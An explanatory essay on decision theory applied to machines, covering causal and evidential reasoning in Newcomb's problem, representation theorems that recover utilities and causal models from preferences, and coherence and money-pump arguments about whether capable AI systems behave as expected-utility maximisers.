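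Uncertainty about the causal model causes a further problem. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, an intervention to smoke and a case of cancer each have a chance of 0.9; on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. On both, smoking doesn't cause cancer, and the intervention and the cancer are independent. But an agent who learns that it has intervened to smoke should raise its probability for the first hypothesis to 0.9. Its probability of cancer then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which counts against smoking even though smoking is harmless. To avoid this, Stern requires that, just before a genuine choice, the objective chances favour none of the options. The choice would then be no evidence about which hypothesis is true, but a deterministic program can't meet the requirement.

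Schwarz prefers an older method developed by the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. We list the causal hypotheses, work out what each act would be worth under each one, and weight the results by the probabilities the agent assigned to the hypotheses before acting. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the million is there (probability q) and that it isn't. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which is again 1,000 more. The calculation doesn't use do() and only requires the agent to keep the weights fixed while comparing acts, which even a fully deterministic machine can do.

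### When an inclination is evidence

Cutting an act off from its causes can also throw away useful information. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose payout rates she doesn't know. Their imaginary casino has found that gamblers' choice of machine depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The gamblers don't realise this. The casino sets the payouts to exploit it:

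| Gambler | Blinking lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on that machine | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Yes | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | No | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Yes | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time. Government inspectors assign players to machines at random and find a win rate of 30 per cent, which is the legal minimum. The two machines have the same win rate as each other in each set of data, so neither the inspectors' P(win | do(machine)) nor the ordinary gamblers' P(win | machine) gives a player any reason to prefer one machine to the other.

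Bareinboim and colleagues propose conditioning on the inclination and intervening on the act. A gambler drawn to machine 1 should compare her chances of winning on each machine given that inclination. Her chances are 15 per cent if she follows it and 45 per cent if she goes against it. Experimenters can estimate these chances by stopping players who are about to play, recording which machine they were going to choose, and assigning them one at random.

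In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm did no better than tossing a coin and won about 150 fewer times than the best possible strategy. A version that took the inclination into account won about 11 fewer times than the best strategy, and one that also started with data from ordinary gamblers won about 1 fewer.

The agent in effect observes her inclination, like the reading on the gardener's rain gauge. Once she knows her inclination, her final choice gives her no further evidence about the hidden causes, so conditioning and intervening give the same result again. Some philosophers have tried to dissolve Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the predictor relies only on your inclination, and you have noticed that inclination, your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. Stern points out that this fails if the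 predictor also foresees whether you will follow your inclination.

### What would justify the assumption?

In the casino, we know which acts the experimenters assigned. An agent that learns from other people's records has to ask whether its own options correspond to interventions in the model it has learned. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) discusses an author who finds that romance novels outsell science fiction, even after she allows for each writer's past sales. This doesn't settle whether she should write a romance, because she may be bad at it. She could also write a science fiction novel that tricks the bookseller's algorithm into classifying it as a romance, but she can learn little from the data about how that would sell.

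She could treat her decision as an intervention on genre if she assumed that her next book's sales depend on genre and past sales in the same way as those of the books in the data. But Johnston and colleagues prove that under this assumption, given enough data on other people's books, she would have to regard the sales of a thousand books of her own as adding nothing to her prediction, which few authors would accept.

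A more plausible route begins with "precedent", meaning that someone has already done whatever the agent can do, in similar circumstances, and the data include the results. Suppose we have records of people who consulted dieticians, sports coaches, family doctors or surgeons about their weight. The groups presumably used different methods. If people with the same final body mass index are equally likely to die whichever group they belong to, the method probably doesn't matter, and someone deciding how to lose weight can treat the decision as an intervention on body mass index.

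This could go wrong if nearly everyone ended up on a diet, or if surgery were more harmful but surgeons' patients happened to be healthier by exactly the right amount. Johnston and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assuming that separate causal mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another. Precedent may be harder to find for a new kind of machine, since some of its options may not have been available to anyone in the data.

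### What does a one-boxer want?

Suppose we watch a machine take only the opaque box, and we know it believes the predictor is 99 per cent reliable. If we assume it follows evidential or functional decision theory, its choice is what we would expect from an agent that wants money.

If a machine takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and we assume that it follows causal decision theory and makes no mistakes, it can't simply want as much money as possible. Taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. We have to give the machine a different utility function, such as one in which it dislikes taking the second box at least as much as it likes $1,000.

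A two-boxer presents the opposite puzzle. On the causal assumption, its choice shows only that it wants money, but on the evidential assumption, it must value a million dollars barely more than a thousand. If u($0) = 0, u($1,000) = 1, and an extra thousand adds nothing to a million, then taking both boxes is worth 0.99 + 0.01 × u($1,000,000), and taking one is worth 0.99 × u($1,000,000). The machine prefers both only if u($1,000,000) is below 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.

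Watching the machine face the same problem a hundred times wouldn't show which decision rule and utility function it has, since each combination predicts the same choice every time. We could instead toss a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and tell the machine we had done so. An evidential or functional agent that wants money would now take both boxes, while a causal agent that dislikes the second box would still leave it. To distinguish an evidential agent that wants money from a functional one, we could use the predictor again, make both boxes transparent and wait for a trial in which the million is there. The evidential agent would take the extra thousand and the functional agent would not.

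## Can preferences among interventions reveal both the utility and the causal model?

Repeating Newcomb's problem a hundred times gave us only one choice to learn from. Suppose instead that we know an agent's whole preference relation, meaning which of any two options it would rather have, including options that nobody will ever offer. Anything we can't infer from this about what the agent wants and believes, we can't infer from a few observed choices either.

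### What Savage's theorem assumes about utility

Savage's 1954 theorem is the classic result of this kind. The agent ranks every possible act. Savage's conditions on the ranking are, roughly:

1. It is complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect which act the agent prefers.
3. The agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state it considers possible.
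4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
6. The agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part never reverses a strict preference.

If there are finitely many outcomes, these conditions hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function. Savage also proved that the probabilities are unique and that the utility function is unique up to a positive rescaling and a shift.

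We can find the probabilities by offering bets. If the gardener is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 if a fair wheel stops on a sector covering 30 per cent of its rim, her probability of rain is 0.3.

This inference assumes that $100 is worth as much to her in the rain as at any other time. Suppose she is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning it if the night stays dry. On Savage's reading, she thinks the two equally likely. But perhaps her roof leaks, so that money is worth four times as much to her when it rains, and she thinks rain has a probability of only 0.2. Both descriptions give the same weight to each state:

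| | Probability (rain, dry) | Utility scale (rain, dry) | Probability × scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's reading | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Leaking roof | 0.2, 0.8 | 2.5, 0.625 | 0.5, 0.5 |

An act's value depends only on the products in the last column. If an act yields a prize with a basic utility of 10 if it rains and 4 if it's dry, its value is 7 under either description. The two descriptions therefore rank all acts the same way, so we couldn't work out which is true even if we knew all her preferences among acts.

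Savage's third and fourth conditions would exclude a gardener who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun. They allow the leaking roof because it multiplies all her utilities for rainy nights by the same factor, so she still ranks the prizes in the same order. The probabilities are unique only if we also assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, and preferences can satisfy the axioms even when it does.

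Fixing this by including the roof in the outcome, so that "$100 with a leak" differs from "$100 without one", raises another problem. Savage's agent has to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, which would now include acts that produce a rain leak on a dry night, and it is hard to see what her preferences about those would be.

But the difference between the descriptions would affect the gardener's choices if someone mended the roof. A gardener who thinks rain unlikely would start to prefer the bet on a dry night, while one who thinks rain and a dry night equally likely would remain indifferent.

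Researchers who infer beliefs from the decisions of language models face the same problem. Suppose a model recommends treatment more often when a patient's test results are bad. It may believe that such patients are ill, or it may prefer treating people with bad results. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) assumes that utility depends on the action and the true state, but not on the information the model receives. Anything in the model's choices that helps to predict the state then counts as belief. The paper adopts this convention because no observation could distinguish the two explanations.

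### Ranking interventions instead of acts

In Savage's framework, an act is a list of what happens in each state, so the agent's beliefs about how its actions cause outcomes are built into the list and not represented separately. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, instead start from preferences among interventions and derive the causal model from them.

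The model has background variables, which nobody in it can change, and ordinary variables, which have equations. The agent ranks interventions that set one or more ordinary variables, and the empty intervention, which sets none. It also ranks conditional interventions, such as "if this is true, do A; otherwise do B", where the condition can involve any variable, including background ones. Since every option is an intervention by definition, the theorem can be stated without settling the dispute about whether a decision should count as one.

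Their example is the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. The rate, inflation, employment and growth can each be low (0) or high (1), and growth is a background variable. In the Fed's model:

inflation = 1 − rate

employment = 1 − rate × (1 − growth)

utility = 2 × employment − inflation

A high rate prevents inflation, but it causes job losses unless the economy is growing. A low rate is worth 1 to the Fed whether growth is high or low. A high rate is worth 2 if growth is high and 0 if it is low. If the Fed gives high growth a probability of 0.6, it therefore values a high rate at 1.2 and a low rate at 1. It would most like to set a high rate if growth is high and a low one otherwise, which is worth 1.6.

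Here we used the model and the utilities to work out the preferences. Halpern and Piermont's theorem gives the conditions under which we can go the other way. The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive, and satisfy five axioms:

- *Cancellation.* Take two equally long lists of actions that, in every possible situation, prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. If we pair the actions off, the agent can't weakly prefer the first list's action in every pair and strictly prefer it in one.
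- *Model uniqueness.* Once the background is fixed, the agent treats at most one setting of the other variables as the one that would occur without intervention. It can be unsure about the background but not about the equations.
- *Definiteness.* For any intervention and any variable it doesn't set, there is some value such that also setting the variable to that value would make no difference to the agent.
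- *Centeredness.* Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing that matters to the agent.
- *Recursivity.* If we draw an arrow wherever the agent's preferences imply that one variable affects another, the arrows never form a loop.

Cancellation covers most of what several of Savage's conditions require. For example, suppose the Fed prefers "raise the rate if growth is high, otherwise do nothing" to "lower the rate if growth is high, otherwise do nothing". Cancellation implies that the Fed must keep this preference if we replace "do nothing" in both options with the same alternative action.

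The theorem is that a ranking satisfies the five axioms if and only if there are a causal model, a probability p for each background c, and a utility u for each complete setting of the variables, such that the agent prefers actions with a higher value of

V(A) = Σ_c p(c) × u(x(A, c)).

Here x(A, c) is the setting that the model's equations produce when the agent takes action A in background c.

### Does the gardener think the valve wets the soil?

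We can see how preferences reveal causal beliefs by returning to the valve. Let X be 1 if the valve opens and Y be 1 if the soil is damp. After a dry night, we ask the gardener to rank three interventions:

- do(X=1): open the valve.
- do(X=1, Y=1): open the valve and also make the soil damp by some separate means.
- do(X=1, Y=0): open the valve and also keep the soil dry by some separate means.

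She is indifferent between do(X=1) and do(X=1, Y=1), but prefers do(X=1, Y=1) to do(X=1, Y=0). We can infer that she expects damp soil if the valve opens. If she expected dry soil, she would expect do(X=1) and do(X=1, Y=0) to have the same result, and would be indifferent between them. That would make her indifferent between all three interventions, which contradicts her preference for do(X=1, Y=1) over do(X=1, Y=0).

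The gardener's indifference between do(X=1) and do(X=1, Y=1) would not by itself show what she believes about the valve. A tenant who is moving out tomorrow and doesn't care about the soil would also be indifferent, whether he thought the valve worked perfectly or not at all. But the gardener's preference between do(X=1, Y=1) and do(X=1, Y=0) shows that she cares about the soil, so her indifference must come from what she expects the valve to do.

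We also need to rule out that she expects damp soil whatever the valve does, as she would after a wet night, so we repeat the test with the valve shut. After a dry night she is indifferent between do(X=0) and do(X=0, Y=0), and prefers do(X=0, Y=1) to both. She therefore expects dry soil with the valve shut and damp soil with it open, which is what it means for X to affect Y in her model.

If she thinks the hose might be blocked, she ranks opening the valve between guaranteed damp soil and guaranteed dry soil. With a one-in-five chance of a blockage, do(X=1) is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.4 to her, compared with 0.6 for damp soil and −0.4 for dry soil. We can solve this problem with conditional interventions, making the state of the hose a background variable and asking for her preferences separately for a clear hose and a blocked one.

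All this assumes that wetting the soil by separate means takes her no effort and that she doesn't care how the soil gets wet. If she has to carry a watering can, or takes pride in her valve, she may prefer do(X=1) to do(X=1, Y=1) even though she expects damp soil from both. We would then need to add her effort or pride to the model as variables.

### What the preferences fix

Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique, for the backgrounds the agent considers possible, exactly when a stronger version of definiteness holds. For each intervention and each variable it doesn't set, there must be only one value that the agent sees no benefit in adding to the intervention. If the soil could also be soaked, and the gardener liked soaked soil as much as damp soil, we couldn't tell which she expected from the valve. Their own example is abstract but has the same structure. An agent's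 preferences therefore reveal its causal beliefs only about differences that matter to it.

The uniqueness result covers the causal model but not the probabilities or the utilities. The theorem defines utility over complete settings, including the background, so the leaking roof problem arises here too. The Fed above gave high growth a probability of 0.6. Suppose another Fed gives it 0.2, but triples all its utilities when growth is high and halves them when growth is low. It values a high rate at 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.2 and a low rate at 0.2 × 3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same values as the first Fed's, and its other preferences also match. We can recover the probability if we assume that neither Fed cares about growth for its own sake, but we can't justify that assumption from their preferences.

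Preferences among interventions also don't reveal which background conditions the agent would like. Adding 100 to the gardener's utility for every outcome on rainy days would change the value of all her actions equally, because none of them affects the weather. Her preferences among interventions on the valve and the soil therefore don't show whether she likes rain.

These changes don't affect the causal model because each test of the valve compares interventions in a single background. Rescaling or shifting all the utilities for that background doesn't change which interventions she is indifferent between. So we can learn how she thinks the variables affect one another within a background, even when we can't learn how likely she thinks that background is.

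An agent that is unsure about the equations violates model uniqueness. Halpern and Piermont suggest adding a background variable that acts as a switch. If the Fed doubts that interest rates affect inflation, we can write inflation = 1 − rate × S, where S is 1 if rates affect inflation and 0 if they don't. This turns doubt about the equations into doubt about a background variable, but the Fed's confidence in each hypothesis is then as hard to identify as its probability of growth. We would also need the Fed's preferences about actions such as "raise the rate if rates affect inflation", which it could never carry out without first finding out whether they do.

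The model we recover is also the agent's own, and it may be false. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe the sun would not otherwise rise. They never skip the ritual, so they never see evidence against this belief. We could detect the belief by asking them to compare skipping the ritual with skipping it and having the sun rise anyway, although nobody can offer them that choice. If they prefer the second option, they expect no sunrise without the ritual.

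### A theorem that keeps Savage's states

*Causality* (Schenone, 2017) stays closer to Savage. A state assigns a value to every variable, such as a citizen's ability, education and lifetime earnings. The decision maker first chooses a policy, which fixes some variables and leaves the rest to nature. She then chooses a monetary bet on the unfixed variables. If she would rather win a dollar when earnings are high than when they are low, she thinks high earnings are more likely under that policy.

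As with the jammed valve, intervening and observing can lead to different beliefs. She may bet differently on a man's earnings if she forces him to go to college than if she sees that he chose to go, because going is evidence of his ability only when he chose it.

Schenone defines one variable as a cause of another if intervening on it, while holding everything else fixed, changes the decision maker's bets on the other. Holding everything else fixed separates direct from indirect effects. If the decision maker thinks ability affects earnings only through education, a policy that changes ability will change her bets on earnings unless it also fixes education.

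Schenone assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility under each policy, considers every state possible, and includes every variable that might confound the relationships. He adds three axioms. First, causes never form a loop. Second, each direct cause of a variable gives the decision maker valuable information about that variable, even if she has already observed or fixed some of the others. Third, if neither of two variables causes the other, and she knows the direct causes of both, information about one has no value to her for predicting the other.

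These axioms hold exactly when a directed graph without loops represents both her beliefs and her causal judgments, and that graph is unique. A fourth axiom requires that, once she knows the values of all of a variable's direct causes, it makes no difference whether she observed or set them. With this axiom, her beliefs after each policy also match the probabilities that Pearl calculates with do().

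Schenone's decision maker receives money rather than the outcomes, so her choices don't reveal whether she wants people to be educated or well paid. His theorem also requires money to have the same utility in every state and under every policy. A mother betting on her son's earnings might want the money more if he turned out poor, and we would wrongly conclude that she expected him to be poor. Schenone can ignore such cases because his decision maker is an econometrician's statistical model, and his axioms concern how the model should treat causes. He doesn't claim that people satisfy them. Halpern and Piermont's agent cares about the variables directly, so their theorem is more useful for finding out what an agent wants, but they have no fixed scale for comparing backgrounds.

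### Applying the theorems to machines

Halpern and Piermont suggest using their theorem to test whether a decision maker's preferences fit some causal model. A full test of a machine would require an enormous number of comparisons. In an example with rain as the background variable, we can set the valve and the soil each to 0 or 1, or leave either alone, which gives nine interventions. Rain, valve and soil have eight possible combinations of values, and a conditional action can prescribe any of the nine interventions for each combination. That makes 9⁸, or about 43 million, actions and over 900 trillion pairs to compare.

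If we assume the axioms hold, we can learn what the machine expects the valve to do from a few comparisons. But this also assumes that some utility function represents the machine's preferences, and we set out to discover whether one does.

Some choices that can't be offered in the real world can be offered in a simulation. An experimenter can edit the simulated soil directly and run the same program repeatedly from the same starting point, which no one can do with the Federal Reserve. If the machine receives its options as text, however, the experimenter must also know how it interprets them. A system might read "the valve is shut and the soil is damp" as an observation and conclude that it rained, when the experimenter meant an intervention. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) proves an earlier theorem about agents that rank descriptions of what to bring about. These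 agents can respond differently to a law that every citizen must earn at least $15 an hour and a law that every business owner must pay at least that much, even if an observer considers the two laws equivalent.

More basically, a machine may have no preferences about most of these options. The neighbour's valve controller, with its stored utilities for A, B and C, has a utility function and a causal model if any machine does. But to test whether the valve wets the soil in its causal model, we need its preference between do(X=1, Y=1) and do(X=1, Y=0). The latter leads to dry soil with the tank water spent, and the controller stores no number for that outcome. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and the theorem doesn't apply. If we added the missing number, the resulting preference would be ours rather than the controller's. The theorem also covers only single decisions, whereas many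 machines act in sequences. Halpern and Piermont leave that extension to future work.

A system's performance can also be evidence that it has a causal model. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent, human or artificial, that generalises well across a suitable range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly. This approach doesn't require the agent to rank imaginary interventions. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as performing well, so we can't use the result to infer what the agent wants.

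A machine might satisfy every axiom without containing the causal model and utilities we derived from its preferences. For example, a program that looked up its preferences in a table of all 43 million actions could satisfy the same axioms as one that predicted the state of the soil and calculated how good that state would be.

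## Can any machine be described as maximising a utility function?

Any machine maximises some utility function if we let the function rank whole histories of what the machine observes and does. For example, a robot might lie on the floor and twitch because a random number generator controls its motors. We can assign a utility of 1 to each twitch that matches the generator's output at that moment and 0 to every other movement. Over ten steps the robot scores 10, the maximum possible. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses a similar example in reply to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that every behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility.

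The construction needs one repair. Suppose the third twitch tips the robot down the stairs and breaks it, so that it scores only 3. A robot that held still at the third step would lose one point but could follow the generator for the remaining seven steps, scoring 9. If we instead give 0 to every step after a departure from the generator's instructions, holding still scores only 2.

The same method works for a valve wired backwards. Opening only after rain was the gardener's worst policy, worth 0.18 to her, but it is the best possible policy for a utility function that gives 1 to opening after rain and to staying shut after a dry night. We can't predict anything with such a function, because we have to know what the machine does in every situation before we can write it. If the machine then does something unexpected, we can write another function that fits.

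### Outcomes fixed in advance

The trick works because we choose the outcomes to suit the behaviour. Suppose we instead fix the outcomes in advance as the gardener's three: A (damp soil, tank untouched), B (damp soil, tank water spent) and C (dry soil). A machine that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no utility function over these outcomes, because no function can satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

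The test gets harder to pass as the machine faces more comparisons. The valve with the rain gauge faces only two, A or B after a wet night and B or C after a dry one. All four ways of wiring it fit some ranking, including the backwards one, which fits u(C) > u(B) > u(A). If we add a choice between A and C, two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, which fit no ranking. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and a machine that tossed a coin for each pair and then stuck to the result would have only about a one in ten million chance of fitting a ranking.

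But we can remove even a cycle by redescribing the outcomes after the machine has chosen. We replace A with "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C", and do the same for B and C, which gives six outcomes. We assign 1 to the three that the machine picks and 0 to the three that it rejects. No cycle can arise because each outcome appears on only one menu (the set of options available at a given choice). Adding the date to each outcome has the same effect.

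Some redescriptions are plainly right, though. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who would like an apple. If the basket holds only one, she politely takes nothing. If it holds two, she takes one. No ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, but nothing is wrong with her preferences, because she cares about not taking the last apple. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept an invitation to tea from someone he barely knows, but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

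In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. A reasonable explanation is that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson says we should treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it is rational to care about being a coward, but not about which options are available as such. So the descriptions of the outcomes should include cowardice, and we can then ask the traveller to choose between mountaineering and a day at home that involves no cowardice. If his preferences still form a cycle, redescribing the outcomes has not made them consistent.

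This rule relies on a judgment about what it is rational to care about, and it isn't obvious how to make that judgment for a machine. A more practical test is whether we can vary the added feature separately from the menu, so that it predicts choices we haven't seen yet. For example, we could tell Sen's guest that there are more apples in the kitchen. If politeness explains her behaviour, she should now take the one in the basket. "A when the alternative was C" fails this test because we can't vary it without changing the menu.

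### The money pump

There is also a reason to expect that capable machines won't have cycles in the first place, which is that cycles can be expensive. In Gustafsson's example, it is 1955 and a dean can offer a new recruit three contracts:

- A: full professor, $5,000
- B: associate professor, $5,500
- C: assistant professor, $6,000

The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. He prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and then $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less.

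A recruit who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. He would foresee that if he swapped C for B, he would then pay to return to A, leaving him with $60 less than he started with. He would rather keep C, so he would stop after the first trade, having paid $20 for a contract he prefers to A.

Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that works on people with foresight. In the dean's office, it would go like this. The recruit holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the meeting:

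1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If the recruit reached the third offer he would accept it, because he prefers C to A. At the second offer he is therefore choosing, in effect, between B and C, and he would take B. At the first, he is choosing between ending up with B and paying $20 to end up with A. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays. He could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

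He might object that "A, bought when I could have had it free" is a worse outcome than "A less $20", and that he would never choose it. This is another redescription, and Gustafsson rejects it, arguing that it is irrational to care about the difference.

Stephen Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI have drawn a general conclusion from cases like this. Their coherence argument runs roughly as follows:

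1. If a machine's preferences don't fit expected utility theory, someone could get it to give up things it values for nothing.
2. A sufficiently capable machine will not let this happen.
3. So a sufficiently capable machine will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

### Machines that can't compare everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people cite for the first step don't establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect certain axioms to expected utility, and neither is about losses. The "Dutch book" results are about guaranteed losses, but they only show that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that if a policy doesn't maximise expected utility for any set of probabilities, another policy does at least as well in every circumstance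 and better in some. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pumps can fill some of this gap, but they need their own assumptions, such as that the agent looks ahead and trusts its later choices. They also don't cover all the axioms. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid a one-in-ten risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be foolish, but the agent gets a little safety for its money, so it isn't strictly a money pump.

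Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange has a preferential gap between them, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the orange to the apple minus a dollar. With a preferential gap, she may have no preference between those either.

We can try to money-pump her by offering to swap her apple for the orange. If she agrees, we offer to swap back for a dollar. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end up a dollar worse off. But her preferences don't require her to make either trade. If she stops after the first, she has an orange instead of an apple and has lost no money.

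She can protect herself completely with a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already declined. Once she has given up the apple, she won't accept the apple minus a dollar, so she keeps the orange. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

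To see why, suppose she declines A and then must choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. This would force her to act against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse and kept A.

Gustafsson assumes that which choice is rational depends only on the options still open. If he is right, the apple she gave up should not affect what she decides to do with the orange. He also argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational. These are claims about rationality, but the coherence argument needs a prediction about machines. An engineer could easily give a machine a list of the options it has declined and a rule against taking anything worse than an option on the list.

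Such a machine need not have a utility function over fruit and money, though its choices within a single run may look just like those of a utility maximiser. If we ran it twice from the same starting point, it might choose the orange over the apple plus a dollar the first time, and the apple over the orange the second time. A utility function that fit both choices would have to assign the apple at least as much utility as the orange, and the orange at least as much as the apple plus a dollar, which is impossible if the machine values money.

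### A pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely, because a machine's internal workings matter too. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership.

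An observer could say that the program likes that exact sequence of purchases, but it is wasting money by its own standards if it has separate tendencies to favour gym membership, better membership and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Grace suggests that the program may then revise its preferences, its designers may revise them, or less wasteful programs may replace it. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We would expect the second car to drive off eventually.

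The strength of this pressure is unknown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists several conditions that must hold before a machine reforms itself. The machine must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The risk of loss must be large enough to be worth addressing, and the machine must respond by becoming more consistent. Grace, the main author, points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

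Organisations can survive with cyclic preferences too. Suppose three company directors rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards decide by majority vote, and this doesn't usually bankrupt their companies, perhaps because rivals rarely know about a cycle or have the means to exploit it. The argument from waste is also weaker for gaps in preferences than for cycles. A machine that remembers what it has declined loses nothing in the money pump for completeness, so it has no reason to fill its gaps on that account.

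Others answer the triviality argument by claiming that capable machines will fit *simple* utility functions. Grace, for instance, expects that AI systems with anything like preferences will start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. The gardener's utility function contains three numbers. For a device that reads a rain gauge on thirty mornings, a function like the twitching robot's, written out in full, would need about two billion numbers, one for each possible record of readings up to each morning.

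Requiring the utility function to be simple makes the claim informative, because a machine's behaviour could fail to fit one. But some simple functions are useless, such as one that gives 1 whenever a machine chooses the first option. A utility function is useful only if we can learn more from it than from a plain description of the behaviour. If we expect machines to care about money or clicks, our reasons will mostly come from how people design, train and select them, and money pump arguments add little.

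### Three views of having a utility function

On the least demanding view, a machine has a utility function if some such function fits its choices. Every machine has one if the function can rank histories. If the function can only rank outcomes that we fix in advance, some machines don't have one, but the gardener's home-made valve still does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked for more. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it acts sensibly on them. If you play against a chess computer, you can't work out what its circuits will do next, but you can predict that it will take your undefended queen. The twitching robot fails this test. The home-made valve barely passes, because "it opens if the gauge is dry" predicts its behaviour just as well as a utility function does. (Researchers have proposed formal measures of how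 much such a prediction gains us.)

On a third view, a machine has a utility function only if a state inside it plays that role. The state must rank outcomes and combine with information about what each act would bring about, and changing the ranking must change the machine's choices accordingly. The neighbour's valve controller has such a state in its three stored numbers.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explain why we can't infer a mental state from a representation theorem. We can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to choose unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and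 believes that a certain act would endanger her, yet he still acts to keep her safe. If we apply the theorem to his choices, we get his old utilities, which no longer describe what he wants.

To rule out such cases, we would have to assume that choices fully determine beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg think this is implausible for people, because beliefs and desires are also connected to emotions, perception and memory. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

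Something like Holmes's injury could happen to the neighbour's controller. Suppose a loose wire lets the rain gauge operate the valve directly, and someone changes the memory so that dry soil has the highest number. The valve's behaviour still fits A over B over C, but the stored numbers now rank C first. On the third view, those numbers are no longer the controller's utility function, because they no longer affect what it does.

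### A planner and a trained policy

A traditional chess program is a planner with an explicit score. It looks several moves ahead, gives a number to each position it could reach, and picks the move that leads to the best number, assuming good replies. It has a utility function on all three views, but which function it has may depend on the view. Suppose the program looks six moves ahead and counts only the value of the pieces on the board. We can predict most of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. But if it could force a win in eight moves by sacrificing its queen, it will probably keep the queen, because a six-move search finds the loss of the queen but not the win. We could predict this from the score the program computes, but not by assuming that it wants to win.

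A policy trained on a reward is harder to judge. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Suppose the gardener trains a valve controller this way, using her own utilities as the rewards: 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. After thousands of simulated nights, the controller opens the valve exactly when the night has been dry, so its choices fit the reward.

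The training algorithm used the reward to adjust the controller, but the finished controller may not use the reward at all, so the reward may not be its utility function. If the gardener deletes the code that calculates the reward, the valve will still open on the same mornings. If she raises the penalty for using water, the valve's behaviour won't change until she retrains the controller. By contrast, if the neighbour lowers the number stored for B below the number for C, his controller will leave the valve shut after the next dry night.

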